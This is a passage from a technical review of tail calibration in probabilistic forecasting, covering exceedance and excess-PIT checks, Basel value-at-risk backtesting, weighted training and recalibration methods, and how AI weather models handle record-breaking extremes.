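Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, make such an assumption for heavy tails. They use the (k+1)th largest observation as a threshold, divide each of the k larger observations by it, and score the ratios against the power law that each forecast implies. The number k grows with the sample size, but more slowly, so the threshold moves further into the tail. Under the log score, the Hill estimate of the tail's shape scores best.

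One simulation study tested whether the log score would identify the true shape parameter, 1, from the candidates 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. It was unreliable with 1,000 observations. With 100,000, it identified the right value in all 100 samples from a Fréchet distribution (the heavy-tailed GEV) at every threshold tested. For a Burr distribution, which approaches its limiting power law differently, it was consistently right only at high thresholds. The theory also assumes independent observations from a single distribution, so it doesn't cover forecasts that change with the weather.

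The mixed flood distribution would be harder still. If floods followed it, H would produce most of them only above about 1,560 cubic metres a second, which one flood in 20,000 exceeds. Observing 100 floods that large would require a record of about two million floods, or more than 600,000 years.

### A user with a fixed threshold

Brehmer and Strokorb note that the tail's shape is often only a tool for extrapolating to a high quantile or an expected shortfall. For a user who needs the probability of exceeding one threshold, a mixture with a small ε may be harmless, because it changes that probability by at most ε. If ε is 0.001 and the true probability is 0.62%, the grid operator's forecast would be between 0.62% and 0.72%. The operator buys protection above 0.5%, so the decision would be the same.

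An engineer who needs to know whether a probability is one in 100,000 has less protection, because the same ε could make the forecast 100 times too high. But at a fixed threshold, any given error in the probability raises the expected Brier score by a fixed amount, so enough data will reveal it. If the true probability is one in 100,000, detecting a forecast ten times too low would take about two million independent cases, or more than 5,000 years of daily forecasts. The engineer lacks that much data, and a different score would not supply it.

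## How can tail probabilities be checked against what happened?

Allen and colleagues check the calibration of the tail directly instead of relying on scores. They call a forecast *tail calibrated* if it correctly predicts both the number of exceedances of a high threshold and the distribution of their sizes. The check can show what is wrong with a tail and in which direction, but unlike a score, it does not rank forecasters.

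### Counting exceedances and measuring their size

The *occurrence ratio* at a threshold t is the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio above 1 means that exceedances were more common than forecast. The sum includes days when the outcome did not exceed t, so false alarms lower the ratio. The alarmist in the earlier example forecast a 100% chance of a shortage on each of 1,000 evenings, and ten shortages occurred, so the ratio is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

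For the sizes, each outcome y above t gets an *excess PIT* value:

z = (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)).

For an outcome above the threshold t, the conditional PIT value is the outcome's position within the part of its forecast that lies above t. A value of 0.9 means that, given an exceedance, the forecast probability of a larger one was 10%. Like ordinary PIT values, these should be uniform. If they cluster near 1, the forecast tail is too light, and if they cluster near 0, it is too heavy. Conditioning the forecast on an exceedance avoids the forecaster's dilemma, as in Holzmann and Klar's method.

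The table shows both checks applied to six invented evenings. The threshold is 48 GW, and each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 GW.

| Forecast mean (GW) | Outcome (GW) | Forecast chance of exceeding 48 GW | Excess PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 50.0 | 31% | 0.78 |
| 46 | 45.5 | 16% | – |
| 48 | 51.0 | 50% | 0.87 |
| 45 | 46.2 | 7% | – |
| 49 | 50.2 | 69% | 0.60 |
| 44 | 43.0 | 2% | – |

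The probabilities add up to 1.75 expected exceedances, and three occurred, so the occurrence ratio is 1.72. On the first evening, the forecast gave a 6.7% chance of exceeding 50 GW and a 30.9% chance of exceeding 48 GW, so z is 1 − 0.067/0.309 = 0.78. All three z values are above 0.5, so the excesses may have been larger than forecast, but three values are far too few to tell.

Allen and colleagues combine the two checks in one curve:

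R(u) = (number of exceedances with z ≤ u)/(sum of forecast exceedance probabilities).

For a tail-calibrated forecast, R(u) is close to u. In the example, the curve stays at zero until u = 0.60, rises by 0.57 at each of the three values and ends at the occurrence ratio, 1.72. A curve below the diagonal can mean either that the forecast predicted too many exceedances or that it made them too small, so it helps to plot the two checks separately as well. Wessel and colleagues combine the checks slightly differently, in a way they find easier to interpret and to use as a penalty in training.

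Strictly, Allen and colleagues require R(u) to approach u as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome, which no data set can confirm. For example, when the flood forecast has a small share of a heavier tail mixed in, the occurrence ratio is 0.98 at the 100-year level and falls to 0.02 only at the million-year level. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) instead applies the checks at one threshold, chosen in advance because a decision depends on it, such as the capacity of a power system.

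### Errors that cancel

A forecast can pass the ordinary calibration check and fail in the tail. Suppose the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between a uniform forecast from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The PIT values are above 0.5 for the first forecast and below 0.5 for the second, but together they are exactly uniform, so the histogram is flat.

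The outcome exceeds 0.9 in 10% of cases, but the two forecasts give probabilities of 5% and 55%, which average 30%. The occurrence ratio is therefore one third. The predicted sizes of the exceedances are also wrong, because the second forecast allows for values up to 2 that never occur. As a result, its excess PIT values are all below 0.1.

This is a simplified version of the "unfocused" forecaster, one of the two in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues whose deliberate errors cancelled out. In that simulation, the outcome is normal, and the forecast is an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy randomly shifted up or down by one standard deviation. In the tail, the upward shift adds much more probability than the downward shift removes. The average forecast probability is 1.85% at the level that 1% of outcomes exceed, so the occurrence ratio is 0.54. The ratio falls to 0.38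 at the level that 0.1% exceed.

Errors can also cancel within the tail. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster whose exceedance probabilities are 1.5 times the true values half the time and 0.5 times the true values otherwise, with the right distribution of excesses in both cases. This forecaster passes both checks at every high threshold. But if the true chance of a shortage were 0.62% every evening, it would forecast 0.93% on half the evenings and 0.31% on the other half. A grid operator who acts above 0.5% would wrongly do nothing on the evenings with the lower forecast.

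The problem shows up when the cases are sorted by forecast probability. The occurrence ratio is then 0.67 for the high forecasts and 2 for the low ones. Shahroudi and Kull therefore distinguish a weak condition, that the forecast probabilities are right on average, from a stronger one, that events occur in a share p of the cases given a forecast probability of p.

### Sorting cases by conditions

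A forecast can meet even the stronger condition without being useful. Allen and colleagues show this with the three forecasters that Taillardat and colleagues used for the exponential outcome with a varying rate: the *ideal* forecaster; the *climatological* forecaster, who always issues the long-run distribution; and the *extremist*, who this time inflates the scale by 40%.

The table gives their occurrence ratios at the level that 1% of outcomes exceed, first for all days and then for each third of the days sorted by rate, where a low rate means large outcomes.

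| Days | Share of exceedances | Ideal | Climatological | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Lowest rates | 98.2% | 1 | 2.95 | 0.44 |
| Middle | 1.8% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Highest rates | 0.03% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The extremist fails both overall checks. It predicts more than twice as many exceedances as occur. It also predicts exceedances that are too large, so 62% of the excess PIT values are below 0.5, whatever the threshold. The climatological forecaster passes both checks perfectly, even though exceedances are three times as common as it predicts on the riskiest third of days and nearly 1,000 times rarer than it predicts on the safest third.

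To expose the climatological forecaster, the evaluator needs to sort cases by outside information that was available in advance, such as temperature or the previous day's rain. Sorting by the forecast would not work because this forecaster's forecast never changes, and sorting by the outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. Allen and colleagues sort a million simulated cases into three groups using advance information, and summarise each group's curve by its largest distance from the diagonal. This distance is essentially zero in every group for the ideal forecaster, but clearly not for the climatological one.

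Real data can rarely be sorted this finely. In a million cases, about 10,000 exceed this level, and only about three of those are in the safest third.

Allen and colleagues also describe a "misinformed" forecaster, who each day issues the distribution for an unrelated day. The number of exceedances is again right on average. But large outcomes tend to occur on days with low rates, when the forecaster usually assumes a higher one, so about three quarters of the excess PIT values are above 0.5. The size check can therefore reveal a forecaster who misjudges the day's conditions, even without sorting.

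### Heavy rain in central Europe

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, a total of 81,548 forecasts with matching observations. Their thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past observations. They compared four forecasts:

- the 51-member ensemble from ECMWF;
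- a smoothed version, a logistic distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation;
- a post-processed logistic distribution, with its location and scale fitted to past forecasts by minimising the CRPS;
- a post-processed GEV distribution, fitted in the same way.

The raw ensemble was too narrow, predicted too much rain overall and did worse as the threshold rose. Smoothing improved its tail but seemed to worsen its overall calibration. Both post-processed forecasts were much better calibrated overall, but the logistic version's tail was far too light. The GEV version's tail was much closer to the observations, but the average CRPS favoured the logistic version by about 1%, so choosing by that score would have meant picking the forecast with the worse tail.

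Allen and colleagues tested the number of exceedances with a binomial test. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distribution functions, to check whether the excess PIT values were uniform. At 10 and 15 millimetres, every forecast except the GEV version had p-values of practically zero on both tests. The GEV version's p-values were as follows.

| Threshold | Number of exceedances | Sizes of excesses |
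|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

They conclude that the GEV forecasts are tail calibrated. This is somewhat generous, because one of the two tests rejects them at the 5% level at every threshold. With thousands of exceedances, though, a test can detect errors too small to matter. The tests also treat all the observations as independent, which makes the p-values too small when one storm brings rain to many stations.

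Another check set each station's threshold at a high quantile of its own record. Forecasts of how often heavy rain occurred became more reliable, but the sizes were still wrong and the post-processed tails were too light. The account of this check does not separate the logistic and GEV versions, so it is unclear how well the GEV result holds up. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies the same two checks to AI weather forecasts.

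### How many exceedances are enough?

If exceedances are rare and independent, a count with an expected value of k has a standard deviation of about √k, so its relative error is about 1/√k. That is 50% for 4 expected exceedances, 20% for 25 and 10% for 100. In the demand example, a century of forecasts would contain about 20 exceedances of 50 GW, so the relative error would still be about 22%.

For very small counts the uncertainty is also lopsided. If the forecast probabilities add up to four and four exceedances occur, the occurrence ratio is 1, but the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 0.27 to 2.6. If the probabilities add up to three and no exceedances occur, the forecasts are probably too high, since that would happen only 5% of the time if they were correct.

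Checking the sizes of exceedances takes more data. Shahroudi and Kull point out that 20 exceedances in a ten-bin histogram leave about two per bin, too few to judge whether the histogram is flat. The extremist's 40% error in scale moves the distribution of excess PIT values at most 0.12 away from uniform. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about 120 exceedances before a gap that small is significant at the 5% level.

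A lower threshold gives more exceedances to check forecasts against. Over the long run, demand exceeds 47 GW about 17 times as often as it exceeds 50 GW, so 30 winters would contain about 100 exceedances of 47 GW. But a forecast can be well calibrated at 47 GW and still give the wrong probability of exceeding 50 GW.

Pooling places also adds exceedances, but not all of them are independent. If k exceedances come in clusters of c, the relative error is about √(c/k) instead of 1/√k. The European data contain about 400 exceedances of 15 millimetres, which would give an error of 5% if they were independent, but 16% if a typical storm produced ten of them. Allen and colleagues assume independence when they derive their confidence intervals. Resampling whole days instead of single station readings would keep each day's storm together and give a more realistic interval, although storms that last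 several days would need longer blocks.

### Bank risk models

Banking regulators have used a check of this kind since the late 1990s. Each day a bank's model gives a *value-at-risk*, the loss that the next day's trading should have a 1% chance of exceeding. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. The current global standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* (version effective from January 2023), requires banks to count exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over that period.

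Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier on the bank's capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 through the amber zone and reaches 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. Jurisdictions adopt the standard at different times, and the EU has deferred its new market-risk rules to January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026).

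The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the binomial probabilities behind the zones, which assume independent days.

| True chance of an exception each day | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of a green result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A model with twice the proper rate of exceptions therefore stays in the green zone 44% of the time. The guidance calls the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in this zone small, which is true of the last two rows but not of the second. If regulators set a stricter limit and rejected every model with four or more exceptions, they would reject 24% of accurate models and still accept 26% of those with twice the proper rate. The Committee uses three zones because no single limit keeps both errors low.

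More data would make the test more reliable. If regulators rejected models with 16 or more exceptions in 1,000 trading days, they would wrongly reject about 5% of accurate models and accept about 15% of models that produce exceptions twice as often as they should. But 1,000 trading days take four years, during which the bank's portfolio and the markets may change completely.

The limits for individual trading desks are looser. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. By the same binomial calculation, a desk with an exception rate of 5% at the 99% level, instead of the proper 1%, would have a 52% chance of staying within the 12-exception limit.

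The multipliers are meant to bring a model with too many exceptions back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a 2% rate, and for a normal distribution the 99th percentile is about 1.13 times the 98th, so the multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.70. According to the guidance, concern about fat tails influenced the increments, but all of them are within about 0.02 of what a normal distribution implies. If losses followed a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bank with ten exceptions would need a multiplier of about 2.3 instead of 2.0.

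Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, describes more formal tests. The best known is Paul Kupiec's from 1995. For N exceptions in T days and a stated probability α, the test statistic is

2[(T − N) ln((1 − N/T)/(1 − α)) + N ln((N/T)/α)].

This is twice the amount by which the total log score would have improved if the bank had forecast the observed frequency N/T instead of α. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Over 250 days, five exceptions give 1.96 and seven give 5.50. Kupiec found that with one year of data, the test would detect a model with three times the proper exception rate only 65% of the time, and with two years, about 90% of the time. If returns were normal, a bank using such a model would hold about 20% too little capital.

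Kupiec's test uses only the number of exceptions, so it can't detect a model that reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. Peter Christoffersen pointed out in 1998 that exceptions should also be independent of one another. His test compares the frequency of exceptions on days that follow an exception with the frequency on all other days. Suppose a bank has the expected five exceptions in 500 days, but they fall on consecutive days. Of the five days that follow an exception, four are exceptions themselves, compared with only one of the 494 days that follow a day without an exception. Kupiec's statistic is zero, while Christoffersen's is about 37, well above the same critical value of 3.84.

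Christoffersen's test also sorts cases by a condition, in this case whether there was an exception the day before. A bank that always reported its long-run value-at-risk could pass Kupiec's test and fail Christoffersen's, because its exceptions would cluster in turbulent periods. Christoffersen's original test considers only consecutive days, so it could miss a pattern of exceptions every other day. He and Denis Pelletier addressed this in 2004 with a test based on the time between exceptions.

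## Can training or recalibration repair the tail?

Forecasters who find that a tail is wrong can retrain the model to give the tail more weight, or correct the model's forecasts afterwards. Both approaches have improved tails in tests, but sometimes made forecasts of ordinary outcomes worse.

### Giving extreme cases more weight

The simplest idea is to show the model more extremes, either by duplicating them in the training data (*oversampling*) or by multiplying their loss. Duplicating each extreme case so that it appears k times has the same effect as multiplying its loss by k, or as discarding all but one in k of the ordinary cases. All three weight a score by the outcome, which makes it improper. If an extreme has true probability p, the model learns a larger probability p′:

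p′/(1 − p′) = k × p/(1 − p).

In the earlier demand example, k was 100, which turned a 0.62% chance of exceeding capacity into 38%.

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, tried a weight that rises with the observed wind speed up to its 90th percentile and is constant above it. On days when the wind exceeded that percentile, the weighted model's CRPS was 26% lower than that of a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. But over all days, its Brier score for exceeding that percentile was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often.

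Forecasters can undo the inflation by dividing the odds by k. A forecast of about 0.38 has odds of about 0.62, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0062, which is roughly the original probability. For a full distribution, they divide the forecast density at each value by that value's weight, then rescale it to integrate to one. This is exact only if the model has learned the weighted distribution correctly. They can also shift all the log-odds by the same amount until the average forecast matches the frequency in data that has not been resampled. Shahroudi and Kull point out that such a shift keeps the forecasts in the same order but can't correct errors that differ between low and high probabilities.

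With this correction, oversampling can still help a neural network, because most small training batches would otherwise contain no extremes. But it only repeats the existing extremes, and a flexible network may memorise them.

### Training on a weighted score

The threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only errors in the forecast distribution above a threshold, is proper and so doesn't reward exaggeration. Wessel and colleagues used it to post-process Met Office forecasts of wind speed two days ahead at 124 UK stations. Their model, *ensemble model output statistics* (EMOS), issues a normal or logistic distribution cut off at zero. The distribution's location is linear in the ensemble's mean, and the logarithm of its scale is linear in the ensemble's standard deviation, with seasonal terms in both. They fitted the model to 21 months of data and tested it on the next 15.

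Training on the weighted score instead of the ordinary CRPS improved the weighted score by about 0.8% on average when the threshold was each station's 80th percentile. At the 90th percentile the gain was about 1.3%, and the best group of stations gained about 2.5%. But at the 90th percentile the ordinary CRPS worsened by 3.6% for the normal version and 2.9% for the logistic one. Across groups of stations, larger improvements in the weighted score went with larger losses in the ordinary CRPS.

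The earlier example of a model with the wrong shape shows how this happens. Errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 95% of days and 3 on the rest, but the forecaster must use the same normal curve every day. The next table adds the normal curve with the best threshold-weighted CRPS above 3, which has a standard deviation of about 1.36. It also adds a *pool*, which averages the two distribution functions with a weight of 0.6 on the first.

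| Distribution | Probability of an error above 1 | Probability of an error above 4 | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 16.9% | 0.46% | – |
| Best CRPS | 17.2% | 0.008% | 0 |
| Best weighted CRPS above 3 | 23.2% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| Pool of the two curves | 19.6% | 0.07% | 0.3% |

Weighted training raises the forecast chance of an error above 4 about twentyfold, but that chance is still too low, and the curve becomes clearly too wide for ordinary days. The pool keeps about two thirds of the improvement in the weighted score, while CRPS worsens by about 15% as much. Both scores square the distance between distribution functions, so a pool's score is never worse than the weighted average of its parts' scores. The pool is also no longer a normal curve, so it can fit the centre and the tail better at the same time.

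Pooling worked similarly for the wind forecasts. Giving the CRPS-trained model a weight of 0.6 kept most of the gain in the tail and avoided most of the overall loss. Wessel and colleagues also tried varying the weight with the distance between the ensemble mean and the threshold, but this was not substantially better than using 0.6 every day.

They also trained a single model on a weighted sum of the two scores, CRPS + γ × threshold-weighted CRPS. With γ = 20, the normal version kept nearly all of the gain in the tail, while the worsening in its CRPS shrank from 3.6% to 1.6%. A pool is easier to adjust, because changing γ requires retraining the model.

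The results also depended on the training threshold. Models trained with thresholds at the 60th, 80th, 90th or 95th percentile did well near their own threshold, but those with higher thresholds had larger losses at low wind speeds. All the models did worse near the 99th percentile.

### Penalising tail miscalibration

A weighted score rewards both calibration and sharpness, so it can still favour a forecast with a miscalibrated tail. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel and colleagues therefore add a direct penalty to the training loss:

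average CRPS + γ × TMCB.

TMCB, the measure of tail miscalibration, combines the two checks from the previous section. Let O be the occurrence ratio, and let z₁ to z_m be the excess PIT values of the m exceedances, sorted from lowest to highest. Then

TMCB = average of |O × zᵢ − i/m| over the m exceedances.

In the earlier example with six evenings, O is 1.71 and the sorted values are 0.60, 0.78 and 0.87. Multiplying them by O gives 1.03, 1.34 and 1.49, whereas the targets are 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The average gap is 0.62, so with γ = 5 the penalty adds 3.1 to the loss. The CRPS has units and TMCB doesn't, so γ has no natural scale and modellers have to choose it by experiment.

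The occurrence ratio is essential to the penalty. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only the uneven spread of the excess PIT values, those values became more uniform, but every other measure got much worse. The model could make the sizes of exceedances look right without predicting the right number of them.

They tested the penalty on three-day-ahead wind forecasts at the same 124 stations, with a threshold of 12.5 metres a second, about the 97.5th percentile. They compared EMOS with a truncated normal distribution, a neural network that outputs the same distribution, and a generative network that produces 250 samples and assumes no particular shape. None had a calibrated tail when trained on the CRPS alone. The table gives the change from that baseline with γ = 5, and a minus sign means an improvement.

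| Model | Added to the loss | CRPS | Overall miscalibration | Tail miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | +4.8% | +187% | −65% |
| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | +0.1% | +14% | −45% |
| Network, truncated normal | Tail penalty | +0.1% | +16% | −2% |
| Network, truncated normal | Weighted CRPS | +0.1% | −10% | −49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +1.0% | +42% | −57% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | +0.2% | −1% | −49% |

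The 187% increase is large because EMOS had little overall miscalibration to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. Even so, adding the weighted CRPS looks like the better choice here, because it cut tail miscalibration by nearly half in all three models with almost no increase in CRPS.

The network results are averages over 100 training runs that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Without a penalty, the 100 networks of each type had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tails varied widely. Some truncated-normal networks had reasonably calibrated tails, while others had severely miscalibrated ones. Both additions to the loss made the tails much more consistent. The networks with the worst tails improved most, but the penalty could slightly harm those already good,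 which helps explain why the average gain was only 2%.

A penalty on *overall* miscalibration was no substitute. It improved the truncated-normal networks' overall calibration by 41% but made their tail miscalibration 59% worse.

### Correcting a finished forecast

Many forecasters can't retrain their model because it is proprietary or too expensive to run again, but they can *recalibrate* its output. Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues proposed the standard method in 2018. If 97% of past outcomes fell below the forecasts' 0.99 quantiles, the method relabels those quantiles as 0.97 quantiles, and does the same at every other level. However, it uses one correction for the whole distribution, so errors that cancel overall can remain in the tail.

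Ordinary post-processing can even make a tail worse. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (Wang, Zhang and Hou, 2026) studied forecasts of daily maximum temperature up to a week ahead in 2022. It defined a record as a temperature above the highest value at that place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. For WeatherNext 2, an AI weather model, EMOS with a normal distribution reduced the CRPS from 0.96 to 0.69 kelvin. But the number of record-breaking days implied by the forecast probabilities rose from 37% to 197% of the number observed. At a threshold one standard deviation above the old record, the corrected forecasts gave nearly seven times the observed frequency, although this estimate uses only 654 cases, many of them related.

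The same kind of correction improved the CRPS of the European centre's physics-based ensemble but worsened its Brier score for records. The raw ensemble had been about right, predicting 1.09 times as many records as occurred, and the correction raised that ratio to 2.81. Wang and colleagues did not separate the effects of the fitted mean, the fitted spread and the normal shape.

A second correction, fitted only to the probability of a record, mostly solved the problem. For each forecast, they used the previous 60 days of forecasts and outcomes to fit a non-decreasing curve from forecast probability to observed frequency. This brought the ratio for WeatherNext 2 from 1.97 to 0.97 and reduced the Brier score by 11%. It performed about as well as a much more complicated neural post-processor that they had trained on another AI model's forecasts with an extra loss term for the tail. But the curve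 corrects only one threshold, and it can't improve the ranking of days by risk because it never reverses the order of two probabilities.

### Separate corrections for frequency and size

PostTail, the method that Shahroudi and Kull propose, corrects the probability of exceeding a chosen threshold t and also the distribution of sizes above it. A curve r, like the one for heat records, turns the stated exceedance probability 1 − F(t) into a corrected one, P′. A second curve s, fitted to past excess PIT values, corrects the sizes. The new distribution function is

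F′(y) = (1 − P′)F(y)/F(t) for y ≤ t, and

F′(y) = 1 − P′ + P′ s((F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t))) for y > t.

In the electricity example, tomorrow's forecast gives a 6.7% chance of exceeding 48 GW and a 0.62% chance of exceeding 50 GW. Suppose demand has exceeded 48 GW on 10% of past evenings with a similar forecast, so P′ is 0.10. The excess PIT value of 50 GW is 0.907. If the tail were right, 90.7% of past exceedances would have excess PIT values of 0.907 or less, but suppose the fitted curve puts that share at 80%, so s(0.907) = 0.80. The corrected chance of exceeding 50 GW is then 0.10 × (1 − 0.80), or 2%. Below 48 GW, the method rescales the forecast but keeps its shape.

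For r, Shahroudi and Kull use a smooth three-parameter curve. For s, they mix 90% of the observed distribution of past excess PIT values with 10% of the uniform distribution that a correct tail would produce.

They tested PostTail on eight standard regression data sets, with the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the training outcomes. Each test used a small neural network trained with one of three losses. The table gives the average tail miscalibration, multiplied by 100. (They define it slightly differently from the training penalty above.)

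| Training loss | No recalibration | Standard recalibration | PostTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 17.4 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| CRPS + weighted CRPS | 16.6 | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| CRPS + tail penalty | 15.0 | 16.1 | 13.4 |

PostTail had the lowest average for every loss and worked best with weighted training. That combination also had a CRPS 7% lower than the original model's, but after training with the tail penalty, PostTail made the CRPS slightly worse. PostTail beat standard recalibration in 80 of 120 comparisons, including all 15 on one data set but only 6 of 15 on another. Its advantage over retraining was less certain. When applied to the CRPS-trained network, it calibrated the tail better than weighted training did in 27 of 40 comparisons and better than the tail penalty did in 23 of 40.

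The formula has a weakness at thresholds more extreme than these. Above the largest past excess PIT value, the observed distribution has reached 1, so only the 10% share of the uniform distribution remains. If no past value was above 0.98, the corrected chance of exceeding 51.2 GW would be 0.015%, compared with 0.1% in the original forecast, even though the method raised the chance of exceeding 50 GW. A smooth curve for s would avoid this sudden drop, but it would require an assumption about the shape of the tail.

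### Negative electricity prices

Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, extend the idea to several ranges of outcomes at once. They apply standard recalibration separately within each range, then adjust the probabilities of the ranges. If a forecast gives range g a probability Δ_g, the new probability is

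c_g Δ_g / Σ c_j Δ_j.

An algorithm chooses the constants c so that the average probability of each range matches its observed frequency. With only two ranges, this multiplies the odds by a constant, as the correction for oversampling does.

They applied the method to hourly German electricity prices in 2019 and 2020, which can fall below zero when generation exceeds demand. The original forecasts, from neural networks that output a flexible four-parameter distribution, predicted negative prices about as often as they occurred but made them too severe. Recalibrating with the method every week, using the previous six months of forecasts, cut the calibration error for negative prices from 0.061 to 0.005, while standard recalibration gave 0.064. The CRPS rose by about 2%, from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour.

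Prices were negative in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020, so six months would typically contain about 80 such hours, enough to fit a rough correction. For a threshold exceeded once a year, six months would provide almost no data to fit. The fitted curve also reaches 1 at the largest past value, so it assigns no probability to anything above it.

### When the bulk and the tail compete

With a correct model and plenty of data, the choice of strictly proper score hardly matters, and adding the tail penalty changes nothing because the true distribution is also calibrated in the tail. CRPS and tail calibration conflict when no parameter values make the model correct everywhere, because the values that give the best CRPS then usually differ from those that give the best tail calibration.

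Wessel and colleagues demonstrate this with 100,000 simulated outcomes and a model that combines two forecasts, whose single parameter is the share given to the first. The first forecast is calibrated overall but not in the tail, and the second is calibrated in the tail but not overall. Fitting with the log score gives a share of 72%, and the combined forecast is calibrated in neither sense. As γ increases, a penalty on overall miscalibration moves the share towards 100%, and a penalty on tail miscalibration moves it towards zero. No share calibrates the forecast in both senses, so more data would not help.

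A more flexible model can reduce the conflict. The 100 truncated-normal wind networks had nearly the same CRPS but very different tails, so the tail could be improved while barely worsening the CRPS. Adding the weighted CRPS to their loss also improved their average overall calibration.

With limited data, the choice of loss matters even for a correct model. In a simulation, Wessel and colleagues drew 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution and a GPD, then tried to recover the location of the normal part and the shape of the GPD. Using the CRPS, they recovered the location well but not the shape, and the reverse was true with the threshold-weighted CRPS. They doubt that Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem about scores and tails matters much in practice. Their simulation only weakly supports this view, because they assumed a GPD tail, which ruled out the hidden, heavier tails that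 the theorem concerns.

Weighted training also needs a lot of data. In the wind study, it consistently improved the weighted score only when the model was trained on enough stations together, and the 90th percentile required more stations than the 80th. Models trained on a single station gained little, although the sizes of their predicted exceedances were generally better calibrated.

Recalibration can make a forecast's tail worse when exceedances are scarce. In simulations with about five past exceedances and forecasts that were already correct, Shahroudi and Kull found that a version of PostTail without shrinkage raised tail miscalibration by 0.26. They reduced the increase to less than 0.01 by giving the fitted correction a weight of m/(m + 50), where m is the number of past exceedances, and giving the original forecast the remaining weight. The correction gets a weight of 9% with five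 exceedances, 50% with 50 and 80% with 200. But when the original tail was badly wrong and there were about 200 exceedances, the version without shrinkage improved it most.

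## Do AI weather models fail on record-breaking weather?

In tests of full ensembles, the best AI weather models forecast heat records better than the leading physics-based ensemble. The results for wind are mixed, and AI models still tend to underestimate the intensity of strong cyclones. These models learn from about forty years of past weather, which gives reason to doubt that they can forecast anything more extreme. The first global test, which was earlier than the ensemble tests, seemed to confirm this doubt, but it compared single-number forecasts, mostly on records that had already happened.

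### The first global test

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. All four are *deterministic*, meaning they give one value for each place and time. The records came from ERA5, a *reanalysis* that reconstructs past weather on a grid by combining observations with a forecast model. A heat record was a temperature above the highest value at that grid point in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, which was also roughly the AI models' training period. Cold and wind records had similar definitions. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The study counted each grid point separately, twice a day, so one heatwave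 can produce many records.

Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had lower wind errors at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' predictions are implicitly capped near the most extreme value in their training data. A physics-based model has no such cap, because its equations also apply to temperatures that have never occurred. Co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that "physics-based models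 remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only observed records raises the forecaster's dilemma. In one check, they compared HRES with GraphCast only where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. In another, they varied how high a forecast had to be to count as forecasting a record. For any given share of records detected, a larger share of HRES's warnings were correct. This check matters because it should not penalise a model merely for being cautious.

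### How much does averaging explain?

Training on squared error pulls forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes, which makes the predicted extremes too mild. HRES is a single simulation of the atmosphere, so it varies about as much as real weather does.

In the earlier example, the outcome is a forecastable part X plus independent noise. The forecasts X and 1.118X contain the same information, but only 1.118X varies as much as the outcome.

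| Outcome | Average forecast, X | Average forecast, 1.118X |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.47 |

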